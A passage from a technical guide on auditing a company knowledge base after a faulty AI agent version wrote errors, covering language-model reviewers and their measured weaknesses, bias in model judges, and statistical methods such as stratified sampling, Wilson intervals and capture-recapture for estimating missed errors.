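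The company should therefore record these entries as unchecked and keep them apart from those that passed. In the worked example, this applies to 6,600 entries until someone finds the source. *LEDGER* (2026), a design for agent memory, puts values introduced by a less trusted source in a separate unconfirmed category and does not retrieve them for answers until a trusted source states the same value.

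### When most entries on a topic are false

Agreement between entries doesn't help if the faulty version wrote most of them. Suppose nine articles give customers 30 days to claim a refund and one correctly gives 14. A majority vote would remove the correct article. Similarly, the consistency filter that Chen and colleagues tested rejected corrections once most stored entries were false.

Weighting sources by their estimated accuracy doesn't necessarily help. The method in *Data Fusion* estimates each source's accuracy partly from how often other sources agree with it. It assumes that every source is more likely to give the true value than any particular false one, and that independent sources make different mistakes. An agent version that misreads the same field every time can break both assumptions.

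Searching for contradictions is still useful here, because it alerts someone that nine articles conflict with the tenth. The finance department's policy document then settles the question, however many articles disagree with it. If no such document exists, the company can check the articles in its 2 March backup, made before version 8 could add to the count. If it has neither, it should mark all ten articles as disputed.

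## Using language models to review entries

In the worked example, 6,600 of the 12,000 entries from the exposure window had no counterpart in a system of record. Many of them still have a source, such as the conversation behind a customer note, that a language model can read in seconds. The model's verdicts can help people decide which entries to read first. But in the closest published test, models accepted most of the unsupported entries they reviewed, so a model's approval is weak evidence that an entry is sound.

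### How a model reviews an entry

1. Split the entry into claims. List any link between two facts, such as a cause or a purpose, as a claim of its own.
2. Fetch evidence for each claim from outside the knowledge base, such as transcripts, signed documents or billing records. Use only evidence that existed when the author wrote the entry, and leave out other entries, since they may be copies.
3. Give the model the claims and the evidence, and ask for one of three verdicts on each claim: supported, contradicted or no evidence. Have it quote the passage behind each verdict.
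4. Count the entry as supported only if every claim is.
5. Compare the model's verdicts with people's on a sample of entries, and use the results to set the threshold for flagging an entry.
6. Pass the uncertain entries to people.

Suppose a customer note from the exposure window contains the sentence "Moved to the annual plan in March because of the price rise":

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
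| The customer moved to the annual plan | The billing system lists the change | Supported |
| The move was in March | The billing system dates it to 2 April | Contradicted |
| The price rise was the reason | The customer asked about the price rise in one conversation and changed plan in another, without giving a reason | No evidence |

The second claim needs a new date, which the evidence supplies. The third needs a wider search, and if that finds nothing, someone should remove the reason from the note. A model limited to the labels "right" and "wrong" would not distinguish these two cases.

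When language models review entries, they will probably miss a larger share of the claims that have no evidence than of the claims that the evidence contradicts. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on flawed chains of reasoning, where they detected 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of missing premises.

How the company asks the model to check an entry also matters. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models checked answers to questions about medical images and accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again did not fix this, because the model's new answer matched the original error 79.0% of the time. A narrower check worked better. One step turned the disagreement between two possible answers into a small factual question, and a second step answered it from the image without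 seeing either answer. This check withdrew 23.9% of the mistaken acceptances but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

The method can carry over to transcripts, but the rates may not, because a transcript is easier to read than an X-ray. The program can prompt the model for the date of the customer's move and compare the answer with the note, rather than prompt it with "Did the customer move in March?"

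### A test on 400 agent memories

*Memory Is a Derivation* introduces DERIVAUDIT, a method for checking whether agents' memories follow from their source conversations. The researchers collected 400 memories that two memory-writing programs had extracted from long conversations. Half of the memories came from conversations in HaluMem and half from LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark for agent memory.

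The researchers first compared each memory with only the passages that the writing program had cited. These passages were insufficient to support 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51.0% of the HaluMem memories. The researchers then added up to 12 passages that a keyword search found in earlier parts of the conversation. The added passages provided support for about 60% of the memories that had seemed unsupported, leaving between 17% and 21% of all memories unsupported. A reviewer that reads only an agent's own citations would therefore reject many sound entries.

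To label the memories, two instances of a language model separately answered three questions about each claim: whether its meaning was definite, whether any passages established it, and whether any refuted it. A program turned the answers into a label, and a third instance settled disagreements. When the researchers reworded the instructions, this method was more stable than choosing a label directly, with agreement scores of 0.81 to 0.91 compared with 0.69 to 0.78. People agreed with 96.0% of the labels in a sample they reviewed, but a model still produced most of the labels.

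The researchers could settle 391 of the 400 memories. Of these, 313 were supported and 78 were unsupported or contradicted. Three open models (Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B) then decided which ones to accept, in three ways:

| Model | What it checked | Unsupported memories accepted | Supported memories accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Whole memory, cited passages only | 84.6% | 90.4% |
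| Qwen | Whole memory, wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen | Separate claims and links, wider history | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma | Whole memory, cited passages only | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemma | Whole memory, wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemma | Separate claims and links, wider history | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama | Whole memory, cited passages only | 83.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama | Whole memory, wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
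| Llama | Separate claims and links, wider history | 88.5% | 97.4% |

The wider history helped the models keep sound memories with incomplete citations. Gemma accepted 58.0% of these when it saw only the cited passages and 95.5% when it saw the wider history. But the extra passages also led Gemma and Llama to accept more unsupported memories. Even with the most detailed check, the models accepted 59% to 89% of these. Qwen's rate fell from 84.6% to 76.9%, but this could be due to chance because there were only 78 unsupported memories.

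### Why plausible facts joined together are hard to reject

In one HaluMem conversation, a woman called Sharon Brown hoped to found a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive circle of friends and contacts. The stored memory claimed that she was building the academy and that her contacts were supporting that effort. A reviewer who looks for the academy and the supportive contacts will find both in the conversation, but no evidence that the work had begun or that the support was for the academy. No passage contradicts either of those claims.

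The researchers tested this pattern with 70 sets of matched examples. When the relevant facts were in different parts of the conversation, Qwen detected only 8.6% of the invalid memories if it judged each memory as a whole, and 11.4% if it checked each memory's claims and links separately.

When the plausible facts were replaced with irrelevant passages of the same length, Qwen's rate of accepting invalid memories, judged as a whole, fell from 88.4% to 10.1%, so the length of the evidence doesn't explain the errors. The models seem to treat several true facts about a topic as support for a claim that combines them.

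Splitting entries into isolated facts makes unsupported links between those facts harder to detect, because the links are lost. In a separate set of 512 test cases, this method detected 16.5% of the unsupported links with Qwen and none with Gemma or Llama. Judging the memory as a whole detected 60.8% with Qwen, 93.7% with Gemma and 59.5% with Llama. The list of claims therefore has to include the links.

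However, a longer list of claims to check can lead a model to reject sound entries. When the researchers asked the models to check four additional true claims for supported memories, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed. The company should therefore list only the claims the entry makes. It should also try judging whole entries, since checking claims one by one used 2.2 times as many tokens with Qwen and caught fewer unsupported links in the 512 cases.

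### What a rejection is worth

The formula for the chance that a flag is right also works for model reviews, with a rejection as the flag and unsupported entries in place of AI-written ones. With the detailed check, Qwen rejected 23.1% of the unsupported memories and 9.3% of the supported ones. If the company already suspects that 15% of a group of entries are unsupported, the chance that a rejected entry is unsupported is:

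0.231 × 0.15 / (0.231 × 0.15 + 0.093 × 0.85) = 30%

An accepted entry still has a 13% chance of being unsupported, so acceptance hardly changes the original 15%.

If 135 (15%) of the invented company's 900 ticket-drafted entries from the exposure window are unsupported, the three models' error rates would give these results:

| Model | Unsupported entries rejected, of 135 | Supported entries rejected, of 765 | Chance that a rejection is right | Chance that an accepted entry is unsupported |
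|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 31 | 71 | 30% | 13% |
| Gemma | 55 | 47 | 54% | 10% |
| Llama | 16 | 20 | 44% | 14% |

Reading the 102 entries Qwen rejected would take about 8.5 hours and uncover 31 unsupported entries, compared with about 15 if the 102 entries were chosen at random. Qwen also accepted 104 unsupported entries, so reviewing only its rejections would leave those in place.

These figures are rough because Qwen was tested on only 78 unsupported memories. It rejected 18 of them, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 34%. The chance that a rejection is right would then be between about 22% and 39%. The company's entries also differ from memories of fictional conversations, so the company would need to measure its own rates.

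To check a language model's reviews, people should label a random sample of entries without seeing the model's verdicts. *MemGuard* (2026) describes an audit of a model that decides which of an agent's experiences to keep as memories. Two researchers independently reviewed 100 completed tasks from each benchmark and counted wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected cases separately. The separate counts are essential because, if 15% of entries are unsupported, a model that accepts everything is right 85% of the time but catches none of the unsupported ones.

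The sample also helps the company choose a cut-off for models that give a graded score. A stricter cut-off misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. At its default cut-off, Qwen accepted 96% to 99% of the unsupported memories, so its results in the table use a stricter one. The researchers chose that cut-off on some conversations and tested it on others, which avoids an overly favourable result. Gemma and Llama gave almost every memory a score close to yes or no, so moving the cut-off would have changed little.

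If 15% of entries are unsupported, a random sample of 200 would contain only about 30 of them. To measure more precisely how often the model misses unsupported entries, people can label more entries from the groups with the most known errors. They should keep these entries separate from the random sample, because including them would inflate the estimate of how common errors are.

### A judge that accepted vague answers

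LoCoMo's published scores depend on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which compares each answer from a memory system with an answer key. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) tested this judge with a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 questions, and the judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of vague answers that named the right topic and missed every specific detail.

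This judge was given the correct answer, but a reviewer of a knowledge base often has to find the evidence first. Vague entries are common in support work. For example, an agent might write "Customer raised a billing question" about a conversation in which the customer cancelled a contract. A model may accept the entry because the conversation mentioned billing. Asking the model what the customer requested, and comparing its answer with the entry, would make the omission easier to see.

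LoCoMo's answer key also had errors, and Penfield Labs found that they affect scores on 99 questions (6.4%). One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the photo's caption describes a red sports car. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. So if a model disagrees with the company's own reference answers, someone should check both. These errors don't affect DERIVAUDIT's results, because it used LoCoMo's conversations but made its own labels.

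### Whether to use a different model

If version 8's model misread a policy document, it may misread it again during the review. The evidence partly supports the common suggestion to use another developer's model for the review.

Models tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Neither the quality of the answers nor explicit knowledge of who wrote them explained the difference.

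Jin and colleagues found a similar bias towards a model's own mistakes. All six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. The models did not know who had written the answers. The researchers allowed for how lenient each model was and how convincing each writer's errors were.

Other evidence suggests that models share a preference for model-written text. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 trials from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. In these trials, five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the other results would predict, which could be due to chance. The analysis would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more. But every model favoured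 model-written text. When choosing between product descriptions, the models picked GPT-4's over a person's 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked GPT-4's 36% of the time.

The experiment used older models, and choosing an attractive description is a different task from finding an error. A model that doesn't favour its own prose might still repeat its own misreading. But the result does suggest that switching models won't remove a general bias towards fluent agent-written entries.

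Hiding the author's name is not enough either, since the bias appeared when authorship was hidden. Models are also poor at recognising their own work. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), models from the second of three generations had an F1 score of 52.3% on their own texts and 54.8% on texts by other models of that generation. So asking version 8's model which entries it wrote would not be a useful shortcut.

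Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second model improves review, using 30 tutorials, presentation scripts and pieces of code by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, did no better than Claude Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work.

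Every outside reviewer scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on tutorials, which resemble help articles, but the author's model did better on code. Of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms, 187 seemed to be about things missing from their training, and most of those claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. A reviewing model could make the same mistake about a new product, so its instructions should require evidence for every "contradicted" verdict.

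Song's paper is a single-author preprint with important limits. All the texts were in Korean, a program decided whether a review had found each error, and no raw output survives from the same-model reviews. Still, the paper gives some reason to add a second strong model, but no reason to replace a strong reviewer with a weak one just for variety.

### When models agree on the wrong answer

A second model adds less than its vote suggests, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors were more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a vote. They asked models to pick the better of two answers and estimated how many independent judges a group was worth:

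*effective number* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models, each with two prompts, had an error correlation of 0.21 and gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they gave about as much information as 1.4 independent judges, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

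Using models from different developers did not help in this group. Strong models from different developers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. Mixing strong and small models raised the effective number to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was less accurate on the main dataset than that of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%). The company should not treat three matching verdicts as three confirmations. Disagreement is more informative because at least one model must be wrong, so a person can review those entries first.

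The same problem limits the benefit of passing uncertain cases to another model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. On Jev's most confident errors, language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model cut costs by more than half in most tests but never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 points over the best single model. People should therefore review the uncertain entries and a small random sample of the confident verdicts.

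### How far the older figures carry over

The highest error rates come from models that are no longer among the strongest. The LoCoMo judge was a small model from 2024, and DERIVAUDIT used mid-sized open models. A stronger model would probably accept fewer unsupported entries.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues tested three strong models and several small open models on two datasets. On the first, the strong models were right 92% of the time and the small ones 66%. On the second, which concerns safety, they were right 71% and 65% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch found that GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were right 70% to 80% of the time in yes-or-no grading against human labels. A single review by GPT-5.4 found 38% of the errors in Song's texts.

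Agents are also getting better, and the errors they still make may be harder to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and one another's solutions to difficult mathematics problems. All three caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model, more easily than errors by the other two. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were worst at finding errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions. If version 8 used a strong model, its errors may be hard for any reviewer to catch.

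The company shouldn't assume that a new model will reliably reject unsupported entries, or that it will accept most of them. Testing the chosen model on a few hundred of the company's own labelled entries will show how well it performs.

### Cost per thousand entries

Rao and Callison-Burch paid $0.063 for 5,003 judgements with Jev. The other models cost between 29 and 984 times as much. Converting these ratios, and assuming that an entry contains three claims and each needs one judgement, gives these approximate prices:

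| Model | 1,000 judgements | 1,000 entries | 12,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.01 | $0.04 | $0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.37 | $1.10 | $13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.83 | $2.50 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.90 | $8.80 | $106 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.10 | $12.30 | $147 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12.40 | $37 | $446 |

The texts in these tests were fairly short, so a review that includes long transcripts could cost ten times as much. Even then, most models would cost less than the staff time. If 15% of the 12,000 entries are unsupported and the model has Qwen's error rates, it will reject about 1,370 entries. Reading those would take staff 114 hours. A more accurate model that costs a few hundred dollars extra can easily save money by raising fewer false alarms.

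### Why the model should only propose changes

The reviewing model should not have permission to edit or delete entries. At Qwen's rates, about 70% of the entries it rejected would be sound, so automatic deletion would remove more good entries than bad ones. Deleting a sound entry can also do as much damage as keeping a bad one. *Memory Is a Derivation* found that, on questions that depended on a particular memory, replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points.

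Automatic rewriting can itself introduce errors. When researchers had models rewrite memories repeatedly, the models often changed whether a memory described an event as planned, uncertain or complete. With Gemma, 15.8% of memories had such a change after the first extraction and 78.1% by the fourth round. The conditions also differed between rounds, so rewriting may not be the only cause.

The company also cannot rely on a model to correct its own mistakes over several rounds. Jin and colleagues had models check and revise their answers over five rounds. Of the initially wrong answers, 67% to 96% ended up wrong but accepted, and at most 5.9% ended up correct.

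A model can also propose a change to an entry that doesn't exist. MemoryPlugin's *How Memory Systems Break in Production*, a guide by a company that sells memory software, describes a clean-up job in which a model tried to merge or delete memories using identifiers that had never existed or that belonged to memories deleted earlier in the run. The guide recommends checking that every identifier is in the list the model received and that the record belongs to the right user. It also recommends replacing long identifiers with short numbers. Mem0, for example, labels the existing memories 0, 1, 2 and so on, and converts the numbers back afterwards.

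Short numbers are easier to copy, but the model can still write 7 instead of 8, and both may be valid. Each proposal should therefore include the current wording of the entry as well as its number, the claim in question, the verdict, the quoted evidence and the suggested change. Before a person sees it, a program can check that:

- the number was in the batch that the model received
- the wording matches the entry with that number
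- the quoted evidence appears in the source
- nobody has changed the entry since the review

If a person approves the change, the system should save it with a full provenance record, including the reviewing model's version. The review is a new way for agents to write to the knowledge base, and a later investigation may need to find its mistakes.

The company should also mark an entry as unreviewed until a valid verdict arrives, so that failed requests aren't counted as completed reviews. Song's original analysis counted 14 failed reviews as reviews that found no errors. At MemoryPlugin, a single failed request made a whole job fail. Each job sent about 14 requests to a model at once, and each request failed about 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one failure was about 50%. In one month, 8 of 16 jobs failed. Retrying individual requests solved this.

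An entire review can also fail without anyone noticing. MemoryPlugin's conversation summaries stopped for two weeks because a password for the model provider was missing, and no alarm went off because it looked as if there was nothing to summarize. To detect this kind of failure, the invented company can mix its 30 known wrong entries into the review. A model with Qwen's rejection rate should reject about seven of them. If it rejects none, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand reviews, something has probably gone wrong.

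## Combining the clues and estimating what was missed

After these searches, the invented company has several clues about many of its entries, such as a date, a fingerprint and a language model's verdict. It can combine them to decide which entries to check first. But some wrong entries have no clue pointing to them, and the company needs a random sample to estimate how many.

### One probability from several clues

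Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability with new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the chance that a statement is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 45% chance gives odds of 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. Each clue has a likelihood ratio: how often the clue appears when the statement is true, divided by how often it appears when the statement is false. The calculation is then:

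*odds after the clues* = *odds before* × *ratio of clue 1* × *ratio of clue 2* × …

*chance* = *odds* / (1 + *odds*)

Suppose a customer note dates from the last week of the exposure window, when version 8 wrote 45% of entries. The note has a fingerprint found in 80% of version 8's entries and 10% of all others. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 10 = 8, which raises the odds that version 8 wrote the note from 0.82 to 6.5, a probability of 87%. If the note lacked the fingerprint, the ratio would be 20 / 90 = 0.22 and the probability would fall to 15%.

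A ratio of zero rules out version 8 regardless of the other clues, so the company should use zero only when it is certain, for example because a backup from before the release already contains the same text.

These calculations concern authorship, so the company should keep a separate probability that each entry is wrong.

### Clues that repeat each other

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent of each other, both among version 8's entries and among everyone else's. *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (2013) points out that this assumption underlies several schemes for combining evidence, including some that don't mention probabilities.

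Clues about writing style are often not independent, so multiplying their ratios can overstate the evidence. Suppose 60% of version 8's entries contain stray asterisks, compared with 20% of the others, a ratio of 3. Multiplying this by the fingerprint's ratio of 8 raises the chance that version 8 wrote the customer note to 95%. However, the classifier behind the fingerprint may already be using asterisks. Staff can check by counting how often the two clues occur together in entries whose authors they know. Both appear in 56% of version 8's entries and 7% of the others, so the joint ratio is 56 / 7 = 8, the same as for the fingerprint alone. The asterisks therefore add no evidence, and the chance stays at 87%. Among 1,000 such entries, the 95% figure would lead the company to expect about 50 by other authors, when there would be about 130.

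*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) found the same problem when comparing ways to combine evidence, where wrongly assuming independence "led to overcounting of evidential support". But *Learning optimal Bayesian prior probabilities from data* (2021) cites 1997 work by Domingos and Pazzani showing that a classifier built on this assumption usually performs well even when the assumption is badly wrong. Both findings can hold because a classifier only has to put each entry on the right side of a cut-off, and an inflated 95% does that as well as 87%. Simple multiplication may therefore be good enough for deciding what to check first, but not for deciding what to delete or for adding up the probabilities to estimate a total.

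The company can test its probabilities on entries whose author is known from a transcript. If version 8 wrote only 70 of 100 entries that were rated about 90% likely to be its work, some of the clues overlap, and the company should replace the separate ratios for those clues with a joint one.

### Estimating the number of errors from a random sample

To estimate how many entries are wrong, the company draws 400 at random from the 12,000 last modified in the window and 400 from the other 38,000. This is called stratified sampling, and each group is a stratum. Staff check every sampled entry against the best evidence they can find, without knowing which group it came from. They count an entry as wrong if it contains a statement that was false when the author wrote it, and they list outdated entries separately.

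| Group | Entries | Wrong, of those checked | Error rate (95% interval) | Estimated wrong entries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the window | 12,000 | 60 of 400 | 15% (11.8% to 18.8%) | 1,800 (1,420 to 2,260) |
| Outside the window | 38,000 | 8 of 400 | 2% (1.0% to 3.9%) | 760 (390 to 1,480) |
| Whole knowledge base | 50,000 | 68 of 800 | 5.1% (4.1% to 6.8%) | 2,560 (2,030 to 3,410) |

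The overall error rate is 5.1% rather than 68 / 800 = 8.5%, because half of the sample comes from the window, which holds only 24% of the entries. About 30% of the wrong entries lie outside the window, so a search by date would miss them. Staff found only eight errors there, so this share could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%.

Checking 800 entries takes about 67 hours at five minutes each. A random sample from the whole knowledge base would need about 1,040 entries to estimate the total as precisely.

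The sample also shows how few of the errors the comparison with systems of record could reveal. If the comparison found every error in the 4,800 entries it covered, 180 in all, the other 7,200 entries from the window would contain 1,620 errors, a rate of 22.5%.

The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, is unreliable when errors are rare. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, give the example of a database in which 90% of the facts are correct and a checker finds all 30 sampled facts correct. The textbook interval then runs from 100% to 100%, as if the answer were certain. In their tests on a database with 99% correct facts, only 20% of these "95%" intervals contained the true value. They recommend the Wilson interval, which the two strata in the table above use:

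(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the number of entries checked, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In the example with 30 correct facts, the interval for accuracy is 89% to 100%.

"95% confidence" means that the method would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples, not that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, argue that an organisation that takes one sample wants to know the probability that its own interval contains the true rate. A credible interval gives that probability, but it requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. For 8 errors in a sample of 400, a credible interval that treats all rates as equally plausible also runs from about 1.0%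 to 3.9%.

None of these intervals accounts for entries that staff cannot determine to be right or wrong. If staff find no evidence about 20 of the 400 entries from the window, the company should calculate the error rate twice, counting those entries first as right (15%) and then as wrong (20%).

### What research says about small samples

Most research on this kind of audit concerns knowledge graphs, which are databases of simple facts that each link a subject to a value, such as a film to its director. Some contain billions of facts, too many to check individually. Auditors usually label a small batch of facts as correct or incorrect, estimate the graph's accuracy and an interval around it, and add batches until the interval is narrow enough, typically five percentage points either side.

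The number of labels needed to estimate a database's accuracy depends on that accuracy and hardly at all on the database's size. With Wilson intervals, a simulated graph of more than 100 million facts needed an average of 131 labels, and a much smaller graph with the same 90% accuracy needed 132. Accuracies near 50% take the most labels to estimate. In one comparison, the average rose from 120 labels at 90% accuracy to 371 at 50%.

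Checking several facts about one subject also saves time. Marchesin and Silvello assume 45 seconds to identify a subject and 25 seconds to verify each fact, so checking three facts takes two minutes if they share a subject and three and a half if they don't. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a common design that picks subjects with a probability proportional to their number of facts, then checks at most a fixed number of facts for each. The company could sample customers this way, since a checker would need to open a customer's transcripts only once to check several notes.

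However, three notes about one customer probably share a source and often an author, so they may all be right or all be wrong. The interval has to be wider to allow for this. In the 2024 tests, on a graph whose errors depended on the subject, intervals calculated without this allowance were too narrow and failed to contain the true accuracy much more often.

Better statistics can reduce the work further. Marchesin and Silvello's credible intervals cut the cost of labelling by up to 47% when the estimate had to be very precise. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, used language models to form the strata. Four models judged whether each fact was correct, a program grouped subjects with similar scores, and people labelled a sample from each group:

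| Database | True accuracy | Labels without strata | Labels with strata from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 91% | 116 | 54 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 224 | 195 |
| FactBench | 28% | 252 | 200 |

The final estimate uses only people's labels, so a poor model makes it less precise for the same number of labels but does not bias it. The models' own verdicts gave poor estimates. DeepSeek-V3 put DBpedia's accuracy at 47% instead of 85%, and all four models underestimated it. But *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024) found that language models tended to overestimate accuracy in an audit of the same database. The company therefore can't assume that a model errs in a known direction and correct for it.

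The usual margin of five percentage points is too wide for the invented company. For the 38,000 entries outside the window, it equals 1,900 entries, more than twice the sample-based estimate of 760 wrong entries. Estimating a 2% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 labels.

### How often the faulty version was wrong

The company can estimate version 8's error rate without knowing which entries it wrote. The window's error rate is a weighted average of version 8's rate and everyone else's. According to the release timeline, version 8 wrote about 30% of the window's entries. If the other authors were wrong 2% of the time, as in the sample from outside the window, then:

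15% = 30% × *version 8's rate* + 70% × 2%

*version 8's rate* = (15% − 1.4%) / 30% = 45%

Version 8 would then have written about 1,630 of the 2,560 wrong entries. Even if the company could identify and delete everything version 8 wrote, it would lose about 1,970 sound entries and keep about 930 wrong ones.

The 45% depends on three inputs, and changing one at a time shows how much:

| Changed input | Version 8's error rate |
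|---|---|
| Version 8 wrote 26% of the window's entries | 52% |
| Version 8 wrote 41% of them | 34% |
| The other authors were wrong 5% of the time | 38% |
| The other authors were wrong 10% of the time | 27% |
| The window's error rate was 11.8% | 35% |
| The window's error rate was 18.8% | 58% |

The 2% is the weakest input. It comes from entries outside the window, many of them older articles by people, whereas version 7 wrote most of the entries in the window that version 8 didn't, and it may have been less careful. Checking 100 entries that version 7 is known to have written would give a better figure. The formula can also produce impossible results, which mean that at least one input is wrong. For example, if version 8 had written only 10% of the entries, its error rate would have to be 132%.

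The dates of the 60 errors also help test whether version 8 is the main cause, because its share of the entries rose during the window. If the 45% error rate is right, the roughly 67 entries sampled from the first week should include three or four errors, and those from each of the last two weeks should include about 14. If the errors are evenly spread across the six weeks, version 8 is probably not the main cause.

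### From authorship to error

With an error rate for each group of authors, the company can convert the chance that version 8 wrote an entry into the chance that the entry is wrong:

*chance of error* = *chance version 8 wrote it* × 45% + *chance somebody else did* × 2%

| Entry | Chance that version 8 wrote it | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First week, without the fingerprint | 2% | 3% |
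| First week, with the fingerprint | 39% | 19% |
| Last two weeks, without the fingerprint | 15% | 9% |
| Last two weeks, with the fingerprint | 87% | 39% |

Even in the last group, most entries are sound. Evidence about whether an entry is true can change the estimates in the final column. Qwen, the weakest of the earlier reviewers at telling sound memories from unsupported ones, rejected unsupported memories about 2.5 times as often as supported ones. If that ratio applies here, a rejection by Qwen would raise the chance that an entry in the last group is unsound from 39% to 62%.

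The calculation assumes that version 8 was equally unreliable on every subject. If it was wrong mostly about billing, the table understates the risk for billing entries and overstates it for the rest. With enough labelled entries, the company can estimate a separate rate for each category.

### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the size of a wild population by catching, tagging and releasing animals, then counting how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works for errors. Suppose one team checks the window's entries against records and transcripts and confirms 900 wrong ones. Another team works separately through entries with version 8's fingerprint and confirms 1,000. Both teams found 600 of the same wrong entries.

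The second team found 600 of the first team's 900, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the errors, its 1,000 imply a total of 1,500:

*total* = *found by team 1* × *found by team 2* / *found by both* = 900 × 1,000 / 600 = 1,500

Together the teams found 1,300 different errors, so about 200 remain unseen. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) derives this kind of estimate for two people searching for papers to include in a literature review. The estimate relies on the searches being independent, meaning that one person finding an item doesn't change the chance that the other finds it.

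The random sample suggested 1,800 errors in the window instead of 1,500. One possible explanation is that neither team could have found 300 of the errors, such as false notes about unrecorded phone calls that lack the fingerprint. In that case, the formula estimates only the errors that the teams could have found, and the true number unseen is 500. Checkers working on the random sample can still catch such errors because 400 entries are few enough for them to phone the customers.

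The formula's result does not reveal this. Chance variation alone would put its total between about 1,460 and 1,540, a range that looks precise but excludes 1,800. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), on counting cases of disease, notes that the cases no search caught are always unobservable and that independence is often questionable in practice.

When searches tend to find the same items, the estimated total is too low, a problem that *On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports is common in public health. Even a slight tendency matters. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulates three searches, in which the second finds 60% of the items that the first found and 50% of the rest. The searches find 87.5% of all items, but the estimate is 95%.

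Dependence can also make the total too high. If the second team skips entries that the first has already corrected, few errors appear on both lists. The lists alone don't show which problem applies. They give three counts (errors found by the first team only, by the second only, and by both), and *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) explains that a model with dependence has more unknowns than observed counts. When both teams rely on similar evidence, the company should treat 1,500 as a probable minimum.

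### Sampling the entries judged safe

Lawyers have a more direct test, from cases in which they must hand over all relevant documents in a large collection. Software ranks the documents, people read the ones most likely to be relevant, and someone has to judge whether the rest can safely be ignored. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. For a knowledge base, elusion is the share of entries judged safe that are wrong.

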